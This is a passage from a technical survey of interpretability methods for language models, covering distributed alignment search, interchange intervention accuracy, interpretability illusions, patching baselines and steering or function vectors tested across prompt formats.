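Holding out names matters more as methods become more flexible. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition based on *MIB* in which one team made significant gains in locating variables. The team used low-dimensional and non-linear maps, which can find variables that no rotation would isolate but can also fit much more than the network computes.

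### A perfect score on an untrained network

In DAS, the alignment map is a rotation. More generally, it can be any reversible function that turns a hidden state into new coordinates, so that researchers can swap some of them and convert the result back. The definition of causal abstraction does not require the function to be linear. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the map can be any such function, then for swaps between inputs, any algorithm that solves a task is a perfect abstraction of any network that meets five assumptions:

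- The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for finite strings of text.
- Different inputs produce different hidden states at every layer, so the network never loses information about its input.
- At every layer, each possible output has some hidden state that leads to it.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
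- The network solves the task.

The proof builds the map layer by layer. Since each hidden state comes from only one input, the map can in effect recover the input, run the algorithm on it and write the variable's value into one coordinate, keeping the remaining information in the others. After a swap, the reverse map turns the new combination into a hidden state that leads to the predicted output. The third assumption guarantees that such a state exists. The network itself need not compute the variable, because the map computes it. Sutter and colleagues describe this construction as a form of extreme overfitting. It requires perfect information about the network, and the theorem does not show that anyone could learn such a map from limited data or use it on new inputs.

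They then tried to learn a non-linear map for Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, using a RevNet, a neural network whose steps can all be reversed. In a sentence such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", the right answer is "Juana". The hypothesised algorithm uses one variable to record whether the giver is the first or second person named, then outputs the other person's name.

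With a RevNet, IIA reached 100% on Pythia models of every size with random weights, even though these models cannot do the task. They fail the theorem's fifth assumption, so the proof does not cover this result. The largest model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer RevNet had near-perfect IIA from the start of training onward. With linear maps, IIA followed the model's own performance more closely and approached 100% only after full training.

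Sutter and colleagues kept the test sentences out of training, but the same names could appear in both sets. When they gave the two sets entirely different names, even the RevNet found no alignment in the random 410-million-parameter model. On the fully trained model, the RevNet still scored 100% and the linear map still did fairly well. Their main discussion mentions only that the map fails on new names, but in their detailed results it fails only on the untrained model. Using new names was therefore a good test, because it distinguished a network that had learned the task from one that had not.

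They also admit that their learned maps generalised to ordinary unseen test data, and they leave the reason for others to study. A random split can detect maps that have only memorised their training sentences, because such maps fail on new ones. It could not detect the problem here, because these maps had learned something reusable, although on the untrained model it worked only when the names were familiar. A 100% IIA on a random split is therefore possible even when the network computes nothing of interest.

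Testing on new names is not always enough either. In the task with two pairs, the objects are random vectors, so the test objects are always new, yet RevNets still scored over 80% on untrained networks. The RevNet had probably learned to compare vectors itself, because a flexible map can learn the algorithm it is meant to detect. Memorisation produces a different pattern, in which the score on the training examples falls as the training set grows. For the algorithm that stores the identity of the first object, a RevNet scored over 99% on its training examples when it had only 1,000 of them, but no more than 55% when it had 1.28 million.

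### Predicting mistakes on unfamiliar prompts

A variable that matters should also help researchers predict the model's behavior on unfamiliar inputs. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) tested this on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The researchers located variables on ordinary prompts, mostly with DAS-style swaps. They then changed the prompts in ways that should not affect the answers and tried to predict which of the model's answers would be correct.

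Their most successful method, counterfactual simulation, is an interchange intervention whose source is an unfamiliar prompt. It takes the variable's value from that prompt and inserts it into runs on several familiar prompts that the model answers correctly. If the outputs change as the algorithm predicts, the method rates the model's answer to the unfamiliar prompt as probably right. This assumes that a model that answers familiar prompts correctly through one systematic mechanism will usually answer other prompts correctly only if it still uses that mechanism.

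The five tasks were IOI, the price task from the Alpaca study (PriceTag), facts from RAVEL, the multiple-choice exam MMLU, and the instruction-following task UnlearnHP. Each task had two kinds of change. Huang and colleagues compared their method with the model's confidence, measured by the probabilities of its output tokens, and with a classifier trained to tell right answers from wrong ones using the hidden state at the prompt's last token. The scores below are AUC-ROC, the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5. The confidence column gives the best score from four ways of calculating confidence.

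| Task | Change to the prompts | Confidence | Last-token classifier | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | Names from another language | 0.77 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| PriceTag | Different currency format | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| RAVEL | Another language | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| RAVEL | Different worked examples | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| MMLU | Distracting text | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| UnlearnHP | Greater length | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
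| UnlearnHP | Rephrased template | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.77 |

Counterfactual simulation was the best method in eight of the ten settings and improved the average score by 13.84% over earlier methods. Tests on familiar prompts would not have revealed most of this advantage. On unchanged PriceTag prompts, the last-token classifier scored 0.96 and counterfactual simulation scored 0.91. When the currency format changed, the classifier's score fell to 0.63, while counterfactual simulation's fell only to 0.86. The classifier had apparently relied on features that accompanied correct answers only in the original format.

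These results are good evidence that some located variables keep their role when the wording, names or format change, but weaker evidence about variables in general, because Huang and colleagues chose algorithms that earlier researchers had already proposed and checked. The advantage shrank where the known algorithm was very incomplete, as on MMLU, whose questions range from international law to abstract algebra and share little except the multiple-choice format. On unchanged MMLU prompts, confidence scored 0.81 and counterfactual simulation 0.79.

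Huang and colleagues also compared IIA with how well hidden states predict whether the model answers correctly. The two rose together until IIA neared 100%, after which the relationship no longer held. Some hidden states in early layers had very high IIA but were poor at predicting errors on changed prompts. They attribute this to the model computing these variables easily whether or not it goes on to answer correctly. When two candidate locations have similar IIA, Huang and colleagues suggest choosing the one that better predicts correctness.

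### Sorting inputs by whether the algorithm holds

An IIA of 78% could mean that an algorithm is roughly right for every input, or exactly right for most inputs and wrong for the rest. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) developed a way to distinguish these cases. They keep only the inputs that the model gets right, find a candidate location for the variable, and swap the internal state there between pairs of inputs in both directions. Two inputs are linked if the model's output matches the algorithm's prediction after both swaps. They then search for large groups in which at least 98% of pairs are linked, and train a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to.

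The simplest example is GPT-2 small, fine-tuned to compute $(a \land b) \lor c$ from three facts about its input. One location in layer 7 seemed to hold the final answer, with an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of about 78%. Sorting the inputs produced a group in which $a \land b$ was nearly always false. When $a \land b$ is false, the answer equals $c$, so a location that holds only $c$ looks as if it holds the answer.

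A short calculation supports this reading. Suppose $a$, $b$ and $c$ are independent and each is true half the time, so that $a \land b$ is true a quarter of the time. If $c$ is true in the source, the prediction and the network both give True. If it is false, they agree only when $a \land b$ has the same value in the base and the source. A location that held nothing but $c$ would therefore have an IIA of

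$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\left(0.75^2 + 0.25^2\right) \approx 0.81$$

This is close to the 78% that Li and colleagues observed. So a score well above chance can come entirely from a different variable that often has the same value.

The second example uses prompts that list ten groups, such as "John fills a cup with beer", and then ask who filled a cup. The hypothesis is that Gemma-2-2B-Instruct stores the relevant group's position and uses it to look up the name. When Li and colleagues replaced the whole hidden state at the end of the question, only 24% of pairs were linked. Sorting the inputs showed that the hypothesis worked mainly for the first three groups and the last one. A classifier that used only the group's position picked out unseen inputs on which the IIA was 90%. The IIA was 98% with a classifier that used features from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks hidden states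 into many features, only a few of which are active at once.

Li and colleagues used MDAS on RAVEL to look for Llama-3.1-8B's representation of a city's language. IIA on held-out data was only 14.3%, but it was about 98% within groups of English-speaking and Spanish-speaking cities found by sorting. An edit with no effect would also score well within these groups, because swapping the language of one English-speaking city for that of another should change nothing. The failures between languages are more informative, and they conclude from them that MDAS had isolated the attribute only by losing most of its content.

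A related method lets the algorithm vary by input. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, fine-tuned GPT-2 small to add three numbers and tested which two it adds first. In the middle layers, no single order of addition fitted all inputs, so they combined several algorithms and assigned each input to one of them or to none. They found a trade-off between the number of inputs the combination explains and its IIA on those inputs. Studies that sort inputs this way should therefore report both, because a small enough group can easily get a high score.

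Sorting also makes it easier to explain away failures by narrowing the concept's domain afterwards. Li and colleagues guard against this by predicting the group of unseen inputs, but those inputs are of the same kind as the ones they sorted, so their groups are best treated as new hypotheses. For instance, if the positional variable works only near the ends of a list, a researcher could predict where it will fail in lists of fifteen groups with different verbs, and then check.

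### Choosing a map, a split and a baseline

A linear map is the safer starting point. Sutter and colleagues compared maps on networks where they knew the right answer, because they had trained each network to follow a particular algorithm. Two algorithms that always give the same output are

$$(p \land q) \lor (q \land r) \qquad \text{and} \qquad q \land (p \lor r)$$

In the network that followed the first algorithm, linear maps gave that algorithm an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100% and the second algorithm about 75%. In the network that followed the second algorithm, linear maps gave the second 100% and the first about 65%. With RevNets, both algorithms scored nearly perfectly in both networks, so the scores no longer showed which algorithm a network was using.

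A linear map may miss a variable that the network stores non-linearly. Researchers disagree about how often this happens in language models, though Geiger and colleagues, in their philosophical reply to the theorem, knew of no case in a pretrained one as of 2025. A low score with a linear map is therefore evidence against a linearly stored variable, but the network may still store the variable non-linearly. Researchers who use a non-linear map can show how the score changes as the map becomes more complex. If only the most complex map scores well, the map may be doing the computation instead of the network.

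To support a claim that a variable does not depend on names, researchers should test on pairs with held-out names. A claim that it does not depend on wording requires held-out templates, and a claim about both requires pairs in which both are new. Researchers also need data separate from the test pairs for choosing the layer and the number of dimensions, because the best of many settings will look better than it is on the data used to select it. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) plots the IIA of different DAS settings separately for in-distribution and out-of-distribution data, so readers can check whether the same settings do well on both.

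Reporting the fitting and tuning scores alongside the final one helps show whether a map failed to generalise or never worked. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) used Boundless DAS to look for the digit that a model carries when it adds four-digit numbers. On 64 held-out pairs, the IIA was 1.6% for one version of the model and 12.5% for another. The scores on the tuning pairs were also low, at 3.1% and 9.4%, so the search had not found a working variable.

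An IIA also needs a baseline. The simplest is the score of a swap that does nothing, which equals the share of test pairs where the algorithm predicts no change. Another is the score of a rival algorithm. In the study of three-number addition, an algorithm whose only variable is the finished sum had a perfect IIA in every layer, because swapping that much of the hidden state carries over the source's answer. Repeating the procedure on a network with random weights shows how well the map can score when the network is untrained, and would have immediately revealed the problem with the 100% scores on IOI. Whole-state patching is also a useful baseline, since a learned swap can have a larger effect than replacing the entire hidden state.

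## Checking that the effect comes from the network and not from the fitted edit

A learned swap can outperform whole-state patching, even though the whole state includes the part that the swap replaces. This can happen because a fitted edit can activate a path to the output that the network doesn't use on ordinary inputs. Testing on held-out pairs may not reveal this, since the path can work just as well for them.

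### A path that only the edit opens

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate the problem with a network of three neurons. It takes a number $x$ and outputs the same number:

$$h = (x,\ 0,\ x), \qquad y = 0\cdot h_1 + 2\cdot h_2 + 1\cdot h_3 = x$$

Neuron 1 varies with the input but is disconnected, because its output weight is 0. Neuron 2 has an output weight of 2 but is dormant, because its value is 0 for every input. Only neuron 3 carries the number to the output.

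With 1 as the base input and 5 as the source, a successful swap changes the output from 1 to 5. The two hidden states differ by $(4, 0, 4)$. A swap along the direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, which mixes neurons 1 and 2 equally, adds $(2, 2, 0)$ to the base state.

| What the swap replaces | State afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Neuron 1 | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Neuron 2 | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
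| Neuron 3 | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| The direction mixing neurons 1 and 2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| The whole state | (5, 0, 5) | 5 |

Swapping neuron 1 or neuron 2 alone has no effect. When the swap is along the mixed direction, the difference in neuron 1 determines how far the state moves, and part of that movement changes neuron 2, which affects the output. The result is right for every pair of numbers, so this direction would have an IIA of 100% on any test set. The only sign of a problem is that neuron 2 now has the value 2, which no input produces.

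Makelov and colleagues found a similar direction in GPT-2 small, on the IOI task of choosing between two names. They used DAS to search for the variable that records which name comes first, and tested on sentences with new names, objects, places and templates. One search covered the MLP activations in layer 8, which earlier research had found to contribute little to this task. The MLP's output matrix maps at least 2,304 of the 3,072 dimensions there to zero, so there are many disconnected directions. Another search covered the full hidden state after layer 8. The scores below show how much each swap reduced the model's preference for the right name. A score of 100% means no preference remains, and a higher score means the model prefers the wrong name on average.

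| Where | Learned direction | Same direction without its disconnected part | Everything at that place |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP activations, layer 8 | 46.7% | 13.5% | −8% |
| Hidden state after layer 8 | 140.7% | 127.5% | 123.6% |

In the MLP, most of the effect depended on a part of the direction that cannot affect the output by itself. Replacing all the MLP's activations slightly strengthened the right answer. Makelov and colleagues also found a direction with a stronger effect after giving the MLP random weights, so the method can find an effective direction in that layer regardless of what the layer has learned.

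Weight edits can work the same way. Makelov and colleagues showed that in layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, a ROME edit is approximately equivalent to an intervention along one direction. When they removed the disconnected part of that direction, the intervention hardly raised the new fact's probability. A fact edit is allowed to open a new path, so it can still count as successful, but its success is not evidence that the edited layer stored the fact.

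### Whether to call it an illusion

Makelov and colleagues call such a direction an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the label in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that inputs make hidden states vary in many directions and that later layers need not use all of them, so even a faithful direction will usually have a disconnected part.

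To show this, Wu and colleagues took neuron 3, the direction that Makelov and colleagues regard as faithful, and removed its disconnected part. What remains is $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$, and a swap along it gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5. The output is lower because the swap formula assumes a direction of length 1, and this one has a length of 0.45. Wu and colleagues write that rescaling would make the loss greater, but rescaling to length 1 restores the full 5. Their objection still has force, because the same procedure gives 2.6 for the mixed direction without rescaling and 5 with it, so the test never favours neuron 3 on this network. The output depends on only one direction of the hidden state, and whatever remains after the removal must point that way. The test can tell more directions apart in GPT-2, whose MLP output has 768 dimensions.

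Wu and colleagues also object that the MLP direction in GPT-2 changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. But the model's preference for the right name can fall by half without changing its answer, for example if that name's probability drops from 50.5% to 50.25%. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components often contribute to one signal, and that three with effects this strong would together change the answer. In another experiment, Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues point out that such a direction may not work for any other fact. Testing it on new pairs would expose this problem.

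The remaining disagreement is about how to describe a network in which several parts cancel out. The three-neuron network can be split into the mixed direction, its counterpart $(1, -1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, and neuron 3. Swapping each one alone changes the output by +4, −4 and +4 respectively. The arithmetic fits a description in which neuron 3 carries the number while the other two cancel, but it also fits one in which the mixed direction carries the number while neuron 3 and the counterpart cancel.

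Makelov and colleagues accept this for their small example. For GPT-2, they think the MLP probably plays no part, because they expect a similar direction in every MLP between two communicating components, and it would be surprising if all those layers took part. Wu and colleagues would see a well-supported case as a discovery about the network's latent structure. In either case, a researcher should not claim that the model normally gets information about which name came first from this layer, because replacing all of the MLP's activity did not have the intended effect.

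### Why a part can do more than the whole

The three changes of +4, −4 and +4 add up to 4, which is the effect of replacing the whole state. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, prove that this holds to first order in any network, meaning when the output is treated as a straight-line function of the hidden state. Let $\Delta$ be the source state minus the base state, and let $w$ be the gradient, which gives the change in output per unit of movement in each direction. A swap along a direction $d$ of length 1 has the effect $e(d)$. For a full set of directions at right angles to one another,

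$$e(d) \approx (w\cdot d)(d\cdot\Delta), \qquad \sum_j e(d_j) \approx w\cdot\Delta \approx G$$

where $G$ is the effect of whole-state patching. A part can therefore exceed the whole only if the other parts together push the output back.

Tanyel and Ayvaz's running example is a film review read by the language model Qwen2.5-0.5B: "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it. Conclusion: This movie is". In the source review, the film is "vile" and the writer "hated" it. They measure the log odds of "terrible" against "great", and write $T$ for the change when they replace the entire input. Patching the whole of the last hidden state before the output also gives exactly $T$, because the output depends only on that state. Patching a single direction learned by DAS gives $2.98\,T$.

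The other 895 dimensions must then contribute about $(1 - 2.98)\,T = -1.98\,T$. Suppose that the log odds start at 3 in favour of "great" and end at 3 in favour of "terrible", so that $T$ is 6. Copying only the learned direction would take them to about 15 in favour of "terrible". Copying only the other 895 dimensions would take them to about 15 in favour of "great", which is strange because the copied values come from a review that calls the film vile.

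This does not require a second mechanism that stores the opposite opinion. The learned direction lies between the direction in which the state changes and the direction that the output reads. A swap along it moves the state further in the output's direction than the source review does, and the remainder moves it back. When all pairs share one output direction, at an angle $\theta$ to the average change in state, the largest possible effect of a single direction is

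$$\frac{e_{\max}}{G} = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{1}{\cos\theta}\right)$$

In the three-neuron network the angle is about 72°, so replacing the state along the best direction changes the output 2.1 times as much as replacing the whole state. It moves the output from 1 to 9.3, whereas the source input gives 5. Across the tasks with two possible answers, the median angle was 79.7°, at which the best direction could have up to 3.3 times the effect of the whole state. At 90° replacing the whole state would have no effect, but replacing it along a direction halfway between the two directions would still have one. If the inputs also never move the state in the output's direction, this is the dormant path again.

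### Changing only the training objective

DAS usually trains with cross-entropy, a loss that keeps falling as the source's answer becomes more probable, even after the effect has passed $T$. Tanyel and Ayvaz retrained it from the same starting directions with a squared error that is lowest when each pair's effect equals its own $T$. They tested the last hidden state of fourteen models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. The median effect was between 1.64 and $3.00\,T$ with cross-entropy, depending on the model, and within 3% of $T$ with the squared error. The network and the pairs were the same, so the difference came from the loss.

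Testing on new pairs did not reliably remove the excess. On the two-name task, cross-entropy DAS exceeded $T$ in all 13 cases that used held-out templates. On some other tasks, changing the template or sentence construction removed the excess, because no direction could then exceed $T$.

Deeper in the network, other words also carry information to the output, so whole-state patching at one word and layer usually gives less than $T$. In six small models, cross-entropy DAS exceeded the effect of whole-state patching at 16,489 of 18,221 combinations of word and layer. Using $T$ as the target for the squared error did not help much, because the network itself produces only part of $T$ at each combination. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead used the effect of whole-state patching at the same word and layer as the target, most of the excess disappeared.

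At the word "cherished" in layer 10, whole-state patching moved the answer by about $0.1\,T$, while DAS moved it by $0.86\,T$. Much of the excess came through attention, because the learned swap made the last word attend more to "cherished". When Tanyel and Ayvaz froze the attention patterns at their values from the base run, the DAS effect fell to $0.09\,T$.

They recommend a check in three steps for any learned effect:

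1. Measure whole-state patching at the same place. Try it alone and together with one other region of the same layer, choose the version with the larger effect on the training pairs, and report its uncertainty on the test pairs.
2. Divide the learned effect by this reference. If the ratio is clearly above 1, attribute the excess to the direction that the objective selected, and do not treat it as stronger evidence.
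3. If the learned edit has an effect but the reference does not, do not conclude that the network uses that place.

In every case, they also repeat the learned edit with attention frozen. The table shows the results of the check for the film review and for a second sentence, "I heard the doctor use the word vaccination and I felt very". Effects are given as multiples of $T$.

| Place | Learned direction | Whole-state reference | Learned, attention frozen | Interpretation |
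|---|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 2 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.30 | No excess |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.86 | 0.10 | 0.09 | Excess, mostly through attention |
| Last state before the output | 2.98 | 1.00 | 2.98 | Excess, none of it through attention |
| "very", layer 12, second sentence | 0.49 | About 0 | 0.43 | No evidence that the network uses this place |

The check compares the sizes of effects, so it cannot establish that a direction is the right one. In the three-neuron network, the mixed direction has exactly the same effect as the whole state and would pass. A direction can also exceed the reference and still be mostly faithful. Makelov and colleagues' direction in the full hidden state scored 140.7% against 123.6% for the whole state, but it closely matched the direction that later attention heads read. The reference can also miss effects, for example those of a variable that matters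 only when researchers swap three or more regions together.

### Hidden states that no input produces

Neuron 2's value of 2 is one example of an intervention producing an unnatural state. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* proves that swapping coordinates one at a time will eventually produce unnatural states unless the natural ones fill a box aligned with the coordinates. For example, if the natural states fill a circle of radius $r$, combining the first coordinate of $(r, 0)$ with the second of $(0, r)$ gives $(r, r)$, which is outside the circle. In practice, steering by a difference of means, reconstruction with a sparse autoencoder, and Boundless DAS all produced states that differed from natural ones.

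A small classifier from the same paper shows how this can mislead. Inputs of class A produce the hidden states $(1,0,1,0)$ and $(0,1,1,0)$, while those of class B produce $(0,0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1,1)$. The difference between the class averages is $(0.5, 0.5, 0, -0.5)$. Adding this steering vector to the first B state gives $(0.5, 0.5, 1, -0.5)$, and the network then outputs A, as intended. It does so only because of a unit in the next layer, which outputs $h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4$ when this sum is positive and 0 otherwise. The sum is 0.5 for the edited state, but it is 0 for both A states and negative for both B states, so no unedited input activates the unit.

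Such an edit can also work in one context and fail in another. In an extended version of the classifier, a number from the context can push the output towards a third class, C. With natural states, the classifier outputs C only when this number exceeds 1.25, but after the edit it does so above 0.75. The edit therefore looks perfect if the number is below 0.75 in every test input.

Leaving the natural range is harmless when later layers ignore the movement, so distance from natural states is not enough to judge an edit. It may still give an early warning that the edit will work poorly on new classes. In experiments with artificial hidden states, the researchers fitted DAS to one group of classes and tested it on another. Larger distances between edited and natural states during fitting went with lower accuracy on the new group, and distance explained 73% of the variation in that accuracy.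 Fitting DAS with a loss that pulls edited states towards natural ones with the same variable values improved accuracy on new classes. On the price task with Alpaca, adding a loss of this type to the usual one reduced the distance without lowering IIA, but that experiment did not test whether the edit transferred better.

### Controls to run beside a fitted edit

Researchers can run four comparisons on the same test inputs as the edit.

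| Control | What to do | Result that supports the edit | Result that counts against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-state patching | Replace the entire state at the same place | The predicted effect, about as large as the learned one or larger | Little effect, or much less than the learned edit |
| Random directions | Make an unfitted change of the same size | Little effect | About the same effect |
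| Untrained network | Repeat the whole fit with random weights | The fit fails on new inputs | The fit succeeds |
| Wrong-target swaps | Edit another object or attribute, or use a source with the same value of the variable | The original target stays as it was | The original target changes anyway |

Whole-state patching should come first, because it requires no fitting and checks that the experiment works. Liu and Chen edited the velocity of simulated objects. Before they judged any smaller edit, they replaced the network's entire hidden state and confirmed that it could continue the new path. If the full replacement fails, the edit may be in the wrong place or the network may be unable to do the task.

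Random directions are a weak control. By the additive rule, a swap along a random direction has on average only $1/D$ of the whole state's effect, where $D$ is the number of dimensions, or about 0.1% in Qwen2.5-0.5B. This is why the random change should be as large as the learned one. A stronger control is to fit the edit again to arbitrary labels. CausalGym, a benchmark of methods for locating variables, subtracts the score on such a task from the score on the real task. Before the subtraction, DAS scored two to three times as high as whole-state patching. Tanyel and Ayvaz calculate from the published tables that, after the subtraction, DAS was no better than whole-state patching on the median task in seven of nine model sizes.

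To make the untrained network, researchers can randomise every weight or only the weights of the layer being tested. Makelov and colleagues' test is more specific because it used a random MLP but kept the rest of GPT-2 trained. Its result is evidence against the claim that this MLP had learned the variable.

Wrong-target swaps reveal edits that push the output the same way regardless of what they are supposed to change. In one control, Liu and Chen changed the velocity of the wrong object, and in another they made the edit at the wrong time. Neither edit reproduced the intended path.

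The mixed direction in the three-neuron network would still pass some of these controls. Swapping it has the same effect as swapping the whole state, and swapping it between two inputs with the same number changes nothing. So researchers should also compare the edited states with states from real inputs, and look for units that become active only after the edit.

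## Trying an activation edit in another format, language or question

An interchange intervention takes its new values from one source input. Researchers more often build an activation edit once, from a set of prompts, and then add it to the model's hidden states on many other prompts. Such an edit can contain anything its source prompts had in common, including their layout and language. Researchers can test for this by building the edit in one format and using it in another, or by keeping the edit and changing the question.

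### How a steering vector picks up the format of its prompts

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, used a common recipe called contrastive activation addition. Each training example is a question $x$ with two possible answers, labelled (A) and (B). One answer, $y_+$, shows the behaviour that the researchers want to control, and the other, $y_-$, does not. They run the model once with each answer letter filled in and save the hidden state at that letter in some layer $L$. The steering vector is the average difference over the dataset $D$:

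$$v = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,\,y_+,\,y_-)\in D}\left[h_L(x, y_+) - h_L(x, y_-)\right]$$

In later runs they add $\lambda v$ to the last token's hidden state. The multiplier $\lambda$ sets the strength, and a negative $\lambda$ pushes the model away from the behaviour.

The subtraction removes whatever contributes equally to both runs, such as the question. It keeps every consistent difference between the two answers, not only the concept. If (A) were always the wanted answer, the vector would also point from "B" to "A", so researchers make each letter the wanted answer equally often. But a model might represent a short-sighted choice in a multiple-choice question differently from short-sighted advice in a conversation. If so, the vector would represent only the multiple-choice version of the concept, and balancing the letters would not help.

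Tan and colleagues tried the recipe on 40 datasets with two chat models, Llama-2-7B and Qwen-1.5-14B. They measured how much the model's preference for the wanted answer rose as $\lambda$ increased. On several datasets, the vector lowered that preference for almost half of the inputs. How well the vector worked on an input often depended on whether the wanted answer was (A) or (B), or "Yes" or "No", even though the training data were balanced. The letter that was easier to steer toward also varied between datasets, so no single correction would have fixed the problem.

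They then added instructions to the prompts that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. To judge transfer, they compared a vector built in setting $A$ with one built in the setting $B$ where they tested both:

$$s_{\text{rel}} = \frac{s(v_A, D_B)}{s(v_B, D_B)}$$

Here $s$ is the slope of the model's preference against $\lambda$, and a ratio of 1 means the transferred vector works as well as the local one. Across datasets, the slopes in the original and new settings had a rank correlation of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen, so the behaviours that were easiest to steer mostly stayed the easiest. However, the vectors were weaker on average in the new settings. All these tests used multiple-choice questions, so they could not show whether the vectors depended on that format.

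### One relation in three formats

Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) tested this in *Causality ≠ Invariance* using relations between words. Each prompt gives a few worked examples of a relation and then a new word, and the model has to infer the relation and apply it. The seven relations were antonym, synonym, category, cause and effect, translation, present to past tense, and singular to plural. Each came in three formats: open-ended questions in English, open-ended questions in another language (mainly French), and multiple-choice questions in English. The researchers wrote 50 prompts for each combination of relation and format and ran them on two Llama 3.1 models and two Qwen 2.5 models, with 7 to 72 billion parameters.

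They built two kinds of vector from these prompts. Each is a sum of the average outputs of a few attention heads, the parallel units that make up a layer's attention. Unlike contrastive activation addition, this method subtracts nothing, so the effect of the prompts' format does not cancel out.

A function vector uses the heads with the largest causal effect. To measure one head's effect, Opiełka and colleagues corrupt the examples in a prompt. For instance, they change "hot → cold, big → small" to "house → cold, eagle → small", so the examples no longer show that the answer for "clean" should be its opposite. The researchers then replace the head's output with its average output on intact prompts. The head's causal effect is the resulting rise in the probability of "dirty".

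A concept vector uses the heads whose outputs depend most on the relation and least on the format. For each head, the researchers calculate how similar its outputs are for each pair of prompts. They correlate these similarities with a table that has a 1 for each pair with the same relation and a 0 for every other pair. A head scores well if its outputs are similar for French antonym questions and multiple-choice antonym questions, but different for English antonym and synonym questions.

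The two methods chose almost entirely different heads. The table gives the number of heads that appear in both rankings.

| Model | Top 5 | Top 20 | Top 50 | Top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 1 | 12 | 28 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0 | 4 | 15 | 39 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0 | 1 | 3 | 13 |

A head with one property is more likely than average to have the other, although the heads that score highest on each are different. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 heads, so two random sets of 100 would share about 10, well below the 28 in the table. The zeros do not mean that the two properties exclude each other, because two random sets of 5 would almost never share a head.

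In Llama 3.1 70B, function vectors from the same type of format were very similar even for different relations, with an average cosine similarity of 0.90. For a single relation, the open-ended and multiple-choice versions were nearly at right angles. The function vectors still grouped by format when the model had to answer multiple-choice prompts with the word itself instead of a letter, so the letter answers don't fully explain the difference. Concept vectors grouped by relation, although they kept some information about the format.

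### What each vector does to "salty"

To see how this affects steering, Opiełka and colleagues wrote prompts with examples of two tasks, such as three antonyms followed by two translations from English to French. One prompt ended with the word "salty". Without steering, Llama 3.1 70B continued the translation task, giving a probability of 49% to "sa", the start of the French word for salty, and 2% to "sweet". The researchers then added antonym vectors built from each of the three formats. The table shows the largest increases in probability, in percentage points.

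| Prompts used to build the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| English, open-ended | "sweet" +56 | "sweet" +49 |
| French, open-ended | "su" +31, "dou" +27 | "sweet" +54 |
| English, multiple choice | "(" +53 | "sweet" +35 |

The tokens "su" and "dou" begin *sucré* and *doux*, two French words for sweet. The French function vector therefore carried both the antonym relation and the language. The multiple-choice function vector mostly made the model open a bracket, because answers in those prompts look like "(d)". If the researchers had tried only vectors from open-ended English prompts, the function vector would have seemed the better edit, at 56 points to 49.

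Function vectors built from Spanish prompts also pushed the model towards French answers, almost as strongly as those built from French prompts, so they seem to carry a general signal for a foreign language. By contrast, when a prompt mixed Spanish antonym examples with translations into English, a concept vector built from English prompts made the Spanish antonym more likely, such as *muerto* (dead) for *vivo* (alive). The vector strengthened the antonym relation, and the prompt still determined the language of the answer.

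Across all the relations and models, function vectors had larger effects when their format matched the test prompt, and often lost them when it did not. Concept vectors had smaller effects that varied less across formats. Opiełka and colleagues selected the heads by comparing prompts in all three formats, which accounts for part of that stability. They also tuned the strength of the edit and the number of heads on antonym prompts, averaging over the same formats. A stricter test would leave one format out when choosing the heads, then try the vector on that format. The Spanish prompts come closest to this, since the main experiments used French.

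Concept vectors also have a narrower use, because they can only strengthen a relation that the prompt already demonstrates. They did almost nothing when the prompt contained no examples of the relation. The heads they are built from also did not show up as causes in ordinary prompts. When Opiełka and colleagues moved head outputs between formats, the five heads with the strongest effect never included any of the top five concept heads. Moving outputs from multiple-choice to open-ended English prompts raised the right answer by up to 23 points, but moving them the other way raised it by no more than 2.

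So neither vector clearly captures a variable that the model uses in the same role across formats. Function vectors come from heads that contribute a lot to the model's answers but represent the relation differently in each format. Concept vectors come from heads with a more general representation, which the model seems to use much less. The concept heads might detect a relation for other heads to carry out, or they might be a backup, but the experiments don't show which.

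### One swap, several questions

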